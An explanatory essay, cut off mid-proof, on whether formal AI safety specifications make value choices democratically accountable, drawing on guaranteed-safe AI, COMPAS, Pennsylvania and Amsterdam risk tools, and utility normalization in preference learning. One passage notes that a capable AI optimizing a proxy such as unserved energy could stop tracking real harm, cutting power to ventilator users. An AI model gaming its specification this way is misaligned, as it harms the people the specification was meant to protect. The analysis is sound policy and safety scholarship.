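# Whether formal AI safety specifications make value choices more or less democratically accountable

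## What a formal safety specification is and what accountability asks of it

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers routinely write such statements for robots, drones and medical devices, so that software can check whether a machine will stay inside a safe region. Some AI researchers want to extend the method to advanced AI in general. A developer would have to prove that a system meets its specification, or bound the probability that it fails, before anyone uses it to run a power grid or design a drug.

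Any statement of what is acceptable has to rank people's interests or risks, and evidence alone cannot settle that ranking, so specifications are a matter for democratic politics as well as engineering. Some researchers expect that expressing these value choices mathematically will make them visible, so that regulators and citizens can dispute them. Critics expect the choices to be hidden in variables, thresholds, scales and definitions of harm that specialists pick and few other people can read.

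### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general proposal, which adds three components to an AI system. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how the system's actions change them. The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

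An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A city faces an electricity shortage, and an AI decides which districts lose power. The world model contains the expected demand in each district, hour by hour, along with the capacity of the lines and the power available. The specification is a single condition on unserved energy, meaning electricity that customers wanted and did not get:

U = Σ (energy demanded − energy delivered) < 110 megawatt-hours,

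where the sum runs over all districts and all hours of the shortage. The AI proposes a plan, the verifier works out U for that plan in the world model, and only a plan that meets the condition reaches the switches.

Suppose plan P cuts 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and leaves 40 people who depend on medical devices at home without power, while plan Q cuts 120 MWh but leaves no such person without power. The verifier correctly passes P and fails Q, because U is below 110 under P and above it under Q. The world model has no variable for medical devices, so the proof cannot include the effect on those 40 people.

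A proved specification can still fail in practice if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε at one in a thousand, that is at least about 97.6 percent over a day. This figure measures confidence that U will stay below 110, not whether limiting unserved energy to 110 MWh was the right choice.

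### The choices behind the verdict

The modeler (whoever writes the world model and the specification) makes at least five choices before the verifier starts. Suppose the shortage lasts four hours, and plan P cuts 25 MWh every hour while plan Q cuts 30 MWh every hour.

| Choice | What the modeler wrote | An alternative | Result under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Energy demanded and delivered | Also count device users without power | The 40 people appear in the model, but the verdict stays the same until the specification mentions them |
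| Definition of harm | Energy not delivered | Loss of power to any home medical device | P fails, Q passes |
| Threshold | 110 MWh | 125 MWh | Both pass |
| Weights | Only megawatt-hours count | Add 0.5 MWh for each device user without power | Both score 120 and fail |
| Time horizon | All four hours | The first three hours | P totals 75, Q totals 90, and both pass |

If the weight for each device user without power is w megawatt-hours, P scores 100 + 40w and Q stays at 120. P stops passing when w reaches 0.25, and Q has the better score once w exceeds 0.5. Engineers can find out how many people use ventilators at home and how long the batteries last, but they can't determine w by measurement.

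Unserved energy is a proxy for harm, and on most evenings it may be a decent one. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm under normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Unserved energy is vulnerable to this because a home ventilator draws little electricity, so switching it off barely raises the total even though it could kill the patient.

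### Accountability as a relationship

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability narrowly enough to apply case by case, though the word often means little more than good government. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a minister's resignation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an actor may report to a parliament that can.

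On this definition, publishing a specification does not make anyone accountable for it. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, because open information does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a particular forum. He also distinguishes accountability from consultation. A panel of residents helping to choose the 110 MWh limit contributes to the decision, but nobody has had to justify the outcome to them. Bovens places accountability after the fact, although officials who expect awkward questions may well act differently beforehand.

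Accountability also applies to people and organizations rather than formulas, because only they can answer questions. In the power-cut case, a vendor may have built the world model, the grid operator may have picked the limit, and a regulator may have approved both. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what and so do not know whom to question. Recording who chose 110, and why, would partly solve it.

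In his account, an arrangement is democratically accountable to the extent that bodies with a democratic mandate can monitor conduct and get it changed to suit their preferences. An arrangement that does badly on this measure can still do well on others. For example, a court that checks whether the operator kept below 110 MWh guards against abuse of power, but it doesn't help voters who think the limit should be different.

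For a single value choice in a specification, Bovens's definition and his democratic criterion yield four practical tests:

- Can the public or its representatives see the choice?
- Can they understand what it does, and to whom?
- Can they challenge it before someone who has to respond?
- Can someone who answers to them change it?

If the operator publishes the inequality on its website, anyone can see the limit. Understanding it is harder, because a reader has to notice that the inequality leaves out medical devices. A patients' group might then take the case of the 40 people to the energy regulator and get a reasoned reply. But the limit would stay the same if it were set in a vendor's contract that the regulator had no power to reopen.

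### The case for formalization and the case against

Formalization means turning an aim or rule in ordinary language into a specification that a machine can check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formalization makes democratic oversight easier. They reason that AI will affect most areas of life, so as many people as possible should have a say in its use, and that people cannot have one if developers specify, train and evaluate systems by procedures the public cannot inspect. They compare AI with other safety-critical industries, where a developer has to state every assumption behind the claim that a product stays within society's risk limits, and the regulator or society at large can dispute any assumption it finds unacceptable. A formal specification would allow the same scrutiny of AI systems.

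In their definition of a guaranteed safe system, the specification encodes society's risk criteria, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The word "ideally" means that deliberation is recommended but not required. If the vendor had picked 110 MWh without consulting anyone, the proof about plan P would be just as valid.

The argument also works better for some specifications than for others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing them from level 0, no specification, to level 7, an encoding of everything people might want. The 110 MWh limit belongs at level 3, a hand-written condition on a limited property, and an outsider can read it. At level 4 the top layer is still logic, but neural networks that nobody has interpreted connect its terms to the world. Such a specification might require protection for "vulnerable households" but use a network to classify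 them, so an auditor could read the requirement and still not know whom it covers.

Critics of formalization accept that a specification is explicit but doubt that this helps the public much. In their view, the important decisions are made before the specification is written, when modelers choose which quantities to model, what to count as harm, and how to put different people's losses on one scale. Modelers make these choices in technical language, and everyone else is told afterwards that the system has a proof. A resident who can dispute a power cut with an engineer would probably need another modeler's help to dispute a world model.

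In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also criticize models that reduce what people care about to utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) or rankings. Such a model can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but it leaves out their reasons, which are the part people could debate. Economists have tried to repair these models by excluding choices made under addiction or on poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide which choices to exclude, and that the preference framework gives no way to decide.

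Both sides can agree that the 110 MWh limit contains a value choice. They disagree about whether, once it is written down, people outside the modeling team will find it, understand it and get it changed. That is largely an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a power grid and a chatbot.

### ARIA's program

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to build "gatekeepers" through its £59 million Safeguarded AI program. These systems would use a world model and a specification to check what other AI systems do. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued that October, offered £3.4 million, about 6 percent of the budget, for work on how gatekeepers should fit into society. It asked how diverse groups could deliberate over specifications and risk thresholds, and which bargaining methods could handle differences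 that deliberation can't remove. It also asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. The nuclear and aviation industries already use these curves to judge acceptable risk. ARIA planned to spend a further £1 million on studies of the effects on society, and expected to issue a call for them around late 2026.

By then the program had changed course. Dalrymple, then its director, said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and that a dedicated team building specialized ones no longer seemed worth funding. In May 2026 the current director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which moves £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models. She judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers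 less likely than before, and the program now aims to make society more resilient instead. Such an agreement might have created a common forum for questioning specifications. Without it, national regulators, customers and the developers themselves have to settle, sector by sector, who may question them.

Ammann also concedes much of the critics' premise. As AI systems take over finding proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully. In Ammann's account, specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and about trade-offs between competing preferences. The thesis lists energy dispatch among possible applications, so the power-cut example is plausible. It also describes a more demanding form of specification than a plain limit, which sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.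 For the power cut, this would add two value choices, the acceptable probability and the baseline outcome to compare the plan with.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams on the social side of the program, working on subjects including law-following AI, the governance of AI research organizations and privacy in verification. Their published work on setting specifications is at an early stage. Markus Brill, who leads the team on aggregating safety preferences, co-wrote the paper with the most developed result. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options a society should consent to when its members disagree, and mentions the actions that an automated grid may take without human approval. Each person scores the options and marks the acceptable ones. The simplest rule admits every option that at least a fixed share of people accept.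 A more elaborate rule, the disapproval veto core, protects minorities by letting a group that makes up a share s of the population block an option if none of its members accepts it and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it.

The 40 device users would get little from this. In a city of 100,000 they are 0.04 percent of the population, so with 1,000 possible plans their veto covers 0.4 of a plan, and they can't block even one unless other residents side with them. Someone also has to choose the share for the simplest rule, which Dong and colleagues leave open, suggesting that some settings may call for 90 percent and others for 40. The veto rule does provide a record of which group blocked an option, which they call "a minimal form of accountability". It falls short of Bovens's definition because nobody has to justify anything. Their experiments use data on elections,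 ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions, so they don't show how people would use such rules to set a limit for a working system.

Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, lead another of the six teams. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls for models that record why people hold a value and how it relates to other values, and describes the approach as still mostly theoretical. The AI & Democracy Foundation's page *Adoption* says that the foundation's part of the ARIA program is designing deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications, but reports no results. Whether members of the public can set a formal specification through deliberation therefore remains an open question, even in the program that has addressed it most directly.

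### What a specification replaces

Grid operators already decide who loses power in a shortage. A specification replaces an existing method like theirs, so its effect on accountability is how much more or less accountable the decisions become.

If a duty engineer currently makes the decision by judgment and keeps no record, nobody outside the control room can see the engineer's priorities, which may shift from one evening to the next. A published limit of 110 MWh would at least give critics something fixed to challenge. But an engineer who knows about the 40 people can spare their streets, and if the engineer doesn't, investigators can ask why afterwards.

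If a legal standard instead requires the operator to take reasonable care of vulnerable customers, a court can decide afterwards whether plan P was good enough, and the families can raise facts that no modeler foresaw. Replacing that duty with a verified limit could leave the families worse off, particularly if the operator can end the case by producing the proof.

Some AI developers use written principles, such as an instruction to protect people at medical risk, and let the AI interpret them. Anyone can read the instruction, but nobody can tell from it whether the system will choose P or Q. Dalrymple and colleagues place this method at level 2 of their scale, natural language interpreted by a black box. By contrast, the 110 MWh limit makes the verdict on each plan predictable, but it takes some work to understand what the limit means for a household with a ventilator.

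The existing method may itself be mathematical. Many developers train AI systems on a reward model, a neural network that learns from data to score behavior, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people typically cannot interpret such a network. If a system trained this way chose the districts, it would trade megawatt-hours against ventilators at a rate that neither the operator nor the 40 people could look up.

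## The fairness theorems and the COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score used in American courts, is the best-known case of mathematics exposing a value conflict. Northpointe developed COMPAS to rate defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges consult it when deciding on pretrial release and, in some states, on sentences. COMPAS is a statistical prediction rather than a safety specification, and nobody has proved that it stays within any limit. But its critics and its developer each relied on a different precise condition that a fair score should meet, and researchers then proved that a score can rarely meet both. If a specification required both, a verifier would have to reject almost every risk score.

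### What each side measured

In 2016, ProPublica journalists tested whether COMPAS treated black and white defendants alike, and described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched the pretrial scores with court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk.

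| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated higher-risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low-risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher-risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been mistakenly rated higher-risk. Northpointe replied that a rating should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race, and that COMPAS did well by that measure, since the rates of 63 and 59 percent are close.

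Both sides calculated correctly. A judge reading a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which Northpointe's measure describes. ProPublica replied that defendants see the matter very differently, particularly those whom COMPAS wrongly labels as future criminals.

### Why a score can rarely satisfy both

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two measures with a short equation. It uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

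- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. By the definition of PPV, each correct label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

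FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people each. In group A the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend, and the score labels 975 of them high-risk. Those 975 are 60 percent of everyone labeled high-risk, so the score also wrongly labels 650 of the 1,500 people who do not reoffend, or about 43 percent. In group B the base rate is 0.4. The score correctly labels 780 of the 1,200 people who reoffend and wrongly labels 520 of the 1,800 who do not, or about 29 percent. The difference in base rates alone produces this 14-point gap, and closing it requires letting the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

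The same arithmetic explains most of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27 percent instead of 23 percent, still far below the 45 percent for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores with no cut-off between high and low risk. They required calibration, which means that in each group, 30 percent of people with a score of 30 percent reoffend. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders as well.

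If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. If x is the average score of reoffenders in the group and y is the average score of everyone else in it, then p = px + (1 − p)y, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If x is the same in both groups, y can be the same only if the base rates are equal or if x is 1, which requires perfect prediction.

The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including human judgment, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. A judge who estimates risk without a score faces the same conflict but normally leaves no record of the estimates, so nobody can tell how the judge resolved it.

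Neither proof establishes which condition should be relaxed. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) analyzes the consequences of some of these choices. To prevent as much crime as possible with a given number of detentions, a court would detain everyone above a single risk threshold. Equalizing false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each race. The paper found that, in the Broward County data, the trade-off between public safety and this kind of fairness could be large.

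### How much a small tolerance helps

The conflict is sharpest when fairness means exact equality, but few people would call a score unfair over a gap of two points. Kleinberg and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate equality, showing that as the permitted gaps shrink toward zero, either the base rates must converge or prediction must become nearly perfect. Moderate gaps still leave some room to satisfy the fairness criteria together.

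In the worked example, suppose the PPV is 62.5 percent in group A and 57.5 percent in group B, while the FNR is 37.5 percent in A and 32.5 percent in B. The false positive rates are then 37.5 percent and about 33 percent. No measure differs by more than five points between the groups, even though the base rates differ by ten. The equation shows only that these numbers are consistent with one another. For a score to achieve them, the available data must predict reoffending well enough. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched for such scores in five real datasets and found that many exist when base rates differ moderately.

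So a society does not have to pick one definition of fairness and give up the others entirely. But somebody has to decide that five points is close enough, and that decision is also a value choice.

### Did the mathematics open the right questions?

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that using algorithms exposes such trade-offs. A manager who discriminates can usually offer some other reason for a decision, and may even believe it. But an algorithm's designers have to specify what it should predict and which data to train it on, and an investigator can run it again with different inputs. The argument depends on regulation to ensure that designers record these choices and that outsiders can examine them.

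COMPAS did not meet that condition. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed some of the factors behind the score but withheld the calculations as proprietary. The journalists managed without the formula because the county had recorded every score and Florida's open-records laws gave them access. The full formula would not have shown them how many people with each score reoffended. The conflict became visible because the predictions and outcomes were both recorded, and such records might matter more than the formula for other systems too.

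Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, make a more modest case for formalization. Computers need explicit inputs and goals, and writing these down can give people something to debate. Computing research can also show that a technical fix will not deliver what its promoters promise, as the fairness theorems illustrate. But Abebe and colleagues warn that formalization can draw attention to whatever is easiest to quantify, and they see computing as supporting wider efforts at social change, not replacing them.

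Green and Viljoen (2020) extend this concern in *Algorithmic Realism*, objecting to a habit among computer scientists of recognizing only considerations that fit inside an algorithm. The COMPAS dispute is open to this objection because its rival measures all rest on the assumptions that a new arrest is the right sign of reoffending, that the score exists to predict reoffending, and that courts should detain people because of a prediction.

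The definition of reoffending substantially affected the numbers. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein found that an error in how the journalists built their dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorted the PPV but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. Definitions also vary between jurisdictions. Pennsylvania's tool counts a new arrest only if it happens within three years and leads to a conviction, under the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, and none of the fairness measures can correct for that.

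Which mistakes are harmful depends on how a score is used. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to direct services to people, who may then benefit from a high score. Where a high score brings a harsher penalty, she shows that the difference in average penalty between two groups' non-reoffenders equals the added penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a high score adds 12 months in the worked example, non-reoffenders in group A serve about 1.7 months more on average than those in group B. If it adds one month, the difference is about four days. A legislature could therefore remove most of this harm by reducing the added penalty, without changing the score's results on any fairness measure.

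### A court and a sentencing commission respond

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016, two months after the journalists published their findings. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen his high COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret formula, and that this violated his right to due process. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

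The court did bar judges from treating the score as the deciding factor, and it required reports containing the score to warn them that the company keeps the weights secret and that studies have raised questions about the score's treatment of minority defendants. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Loomis had found a forum, in Bovens's sense, but nobody had to explain the weights to it or justify preferring one kind of fairness to another.

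Pennsylvania's process was much more open. In 2010 its legislature ordered a state commission to adopt a risk score for sentencing. The commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019 and held 19 public hearings. *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, in The Regulatory Review, criticizes the result but describes the process as remarkably transparent and responsive compared with other states'.

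The last of the five, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), records an argument much like the one over COMPAS. Students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool at the commission's request. They found that 48 percent of the people it labeled high-risk did not reoffend, and recommended using it only to identify low-risk people. The commission replied that the students had looked at only one kind of accuracy. The tool had correctly predicted the outcome for 77 percent of the people who reoffended and 64 percent of those who did not.

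Roughly half of the defendants labeled high-risk did not reoffend. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group, said the label was no better than a coin toss. This slightly understates the label's accuracy, because only about a third of the people in the commission's data reoffended, so picking people at random would have been right about a third of the time.

The commission was less open about the threshold for high risk. It preferred a cut-off one standard deviation above the average score, which put about 16 percent of offenders in the high-risk group. It thought a statistical rule avoided the "political/unsystematic process" of weighing false positives against false negatives. But any cut-off produces some ratio of false positives to false negatives, so adopting the rule was a value choice that no one had to defend. The choice matters because estimates that Chouldechova cites put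 the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. After the students' review, the commission raised the cut-off from 10 points to 12, which left just under 5 percent of offenders in the high-risk group.

Public pressure changed other parts of the tool. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing dropped a separate scale for crimes against people, which had produced too many false positives. It also stopped showing judges the risk labels, as the state bar association had suggested. Judges now see only a note recommending that they seek more information about a defendant whose score is unusually high or low. This protects defendants from a prejudicial label, but it abandoned the commission's earlier plan to give judges every factor in the score and the score's error rates in the name of complete transparency.

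Some critics wanted no tool at all. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group, told the commission that such scores perpetuate racial bias and fail to reduce incarceration. The commission could not grant that request, because the 2010 law required it to adopt a tool. It approved the final version by 7 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019), and the tool took effect in July 2020. A bill in the Pennsylvania General Assembly, *HB1799* (2019), would have repealed the requirement, but FindLaw's text of the statute still contained it in January 2025.

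Nine years of argument had made the formula more accountable, but the effect on sentencing appears to have been slight. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignore the tool. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam gave the people affected a say before its system went live. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained versions of the model, and the city ran their tests on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased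 welfare fraud algorithm* shows how the original model performed under four definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
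| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

This definition can count the burden as equal even when people with nothing to investigate are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. By the figures in the table, about 53 percent of Dutch applicants in this dataset had nothing to investigate, against about 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one. Someone told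 only that the burden was equal would be unlikely to guess this.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare recipients. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that city staff presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 and, in response to the council's objections, cut the number of variables and removed age. But the council opposed the whole idea, writing in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the experiment disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

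The city went ahead anyway. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to run the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said that the council was being informed rather than asked to vote. The people most affected could influence the model's inputs, but neither they nor their elected representatives got to decide whether the city should use a model.

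Early tests showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, so the city reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In the live pilot, which ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and investigations were barely more likely to find a problem.

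In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. This is close to what supporters of formalization would expect, since a measured result reached an official accountable to elected representatives and he changed course. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness* now lists the model as out of use.

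For comparison, the city had also measured bias among the caseworkers whose screening the project was meant to replace, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the pilot ended, screening went back to those caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

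## How the scaling of preferences can decide the outcome

The fairness measures in the COMPAS and Amsterdam disputes count people, so each wrongly flagged person adds the same amount to the total. Preferences have no such unit. Suppose the city in the power-cut example tells its AI to pick the plan that residents prefer overall. Some residents barely mind an evening without power and others mind a great deal, so someone has to put their preferences on one scale before adding them up. A rule for doing this with different people's utilities, or preference scores, is called a utility normalization. ARIA funds research on combining safety preferences, and any method that adds up utilities needs such a rule.

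### Why choices do not supply a common scale

People's choices show the order of their preferences, and their choices between gambles also show something about how strong those preferences are. Suppose a resident scores plan A at 1, plan B at 0 and plan D at 0.4. She would then be equally content with D for certain or with a gamble that gives her A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise. Scores of 10, 0 and 4 describe the same choices, so multiplying all her scores by ten changes nothing anyone could observe in her behavior. But it gives her ten times as much influence when residents' scores are added together.

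The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. He was willing to count everyone equally, but considered that an ethical assumption from outside economics.

One response is to drop the scale and use only rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this approach has a limit. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, the social ranking must follow every strict preference of one particular person. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to AI systems trained on human feedback. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the problem remains even when we know how strongly each person prefers one option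 to another, if those strengths cannot be compared between people. He also argued that rough comparisons are often enough. For example, few would doubt that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding utilities up. It assumes that each person, and society as a whole, chooses between gambles by expected utility, and that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem does not fix the weights, which depend on the scale chosen for each person's utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models on varied preferences, relies on the theorem in an appendix to justify averaging users' utilities. It acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem concerns gambles, while its own utilities are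 for definite outcomes.

### Four plans and three winners

Suppose two districts score four power-cut plans, and each district counts as one person. (This is already a value choice, because it gives the districts equal standing whatever their populations.) Three common rules for choosing the best plan then give different results.

- **Range normalization** gives each district's worst plan 0 and its best plan 1. A score s becomes (s − lowest)/(highest − lowest).
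- **Variance normalization** subtracts the district's average score and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread.
- **The worst-off rule** adds nothing up. It picks the plan whose lowest score is highest.

| Plan | District 1 | District 2 | Range-scaled sum | Variance-scaled sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | **1.05** | 0.160 | 0.05 |
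| B | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | **0.183** | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.034 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.377 | **0.4** |

The scores already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization does not change them and A wins. For variance normalization, District 1's average is 0.6 and its variance is (0.16 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04)/4 = 0.18, so its standard deviation is about 0.424. District 2's average is 0.3625 and its standard deviation is about 0.399. Plan A scores (1 − 0.6)/0.424 + (0.05 − 0.3625)/0.399, or 0.943 − 0.783 = 0.160. The same calculation gives B a score of 0.183, so B wins. The worst-off rule picks D, which isn't ranked last by either district, though neither likes it much.

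Nobody had a reason to choose plan C, because A is exactly as good for District 1 and slightly better for District 2. But removing C changes both districts' averages and standard deviations. District 1 then has an average of 0.467 and a standard deviation of 0.411, and District 2 has 0.483 and 0.392. Plan A scores 1.298 − 1.105 = 0.193 and B scores 0.182, so the variance-scaled sum now picks A.

The reversal comes from a change in the weight given to District 2's scores. If they count w times as much as District 1's, A totals 1 + 0.05w and B totals w, so A wins when w is below 1/0.95, or about 1.053. Variance normalization sets w at 1.063 when C is on the list and at 1.048 when it is not. Deleting C therefore moves A ahead of B, although neither district has changed its mind. Deleting C also affects range normalization. Without C, District 2's lowest score is its 0.05 for A, and rescaling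 that to 0 leaves A and B tied at 1. The worst-off rule still picks D. No positive weight would make D win a weighted sum, so choosing D means rejecting sums altogether.

A modeler who wanted B could therefore get it by adding a plan that nobody would choose. Election researchers know this weakness. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010), which analyzes ways of rigging an election by changing who may stand or vote, notes that range normalization makes the effect of changing the candidates more complex. The modeler could prevent this manipulation by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for instance with no power cut at 1 and a total blackout at 0. But the modeler would then be deciding that a total blackout is equally bad for everyone, giving it a 0 both for a household whose freezer would thaw and for one whose ventilator would stop.

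Scaling each person's scores separately can also make an option beat one that everyone prefers, if people score only some of the options. Suppose two residents both rank four plans Z, Y, X, W, from best to worst. One scores only W and X, and the other scores only Y and Z. Range normalization gives X a 1 and Y a 0, so X beats Y although both residents prefer Y. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves a general version of this result for reasonable methods that normalize each voter's scores separately and then combine them option by option.

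AI researchers routinely make such choices. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares four ways to treat the scores of people who mark errors in machine translations, one of which leaves the scores unchanged. Researchers usually rescale scores so that harsh raters don't dominate the final ranking. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing between a language model's possible answers, puts several automatic scorers on one scale by normalizing the variance of their scores across the available answers. Adding or removing an answer can change that scale, just as deleting plan C did.

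### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually show people two responses and record which one they prefer, rather than asking for scores. They then fit a reward model to these choices and train the chatbot to produce responses with high reward. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response x to response y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). Here r is the reward, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1 as t increases.

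A reward model gives each response a single reward, but the people comparing responses may disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the model to their comparisons then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to another response. The theorem covers any hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. It assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any value.

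Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, every response y satisfies

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z,

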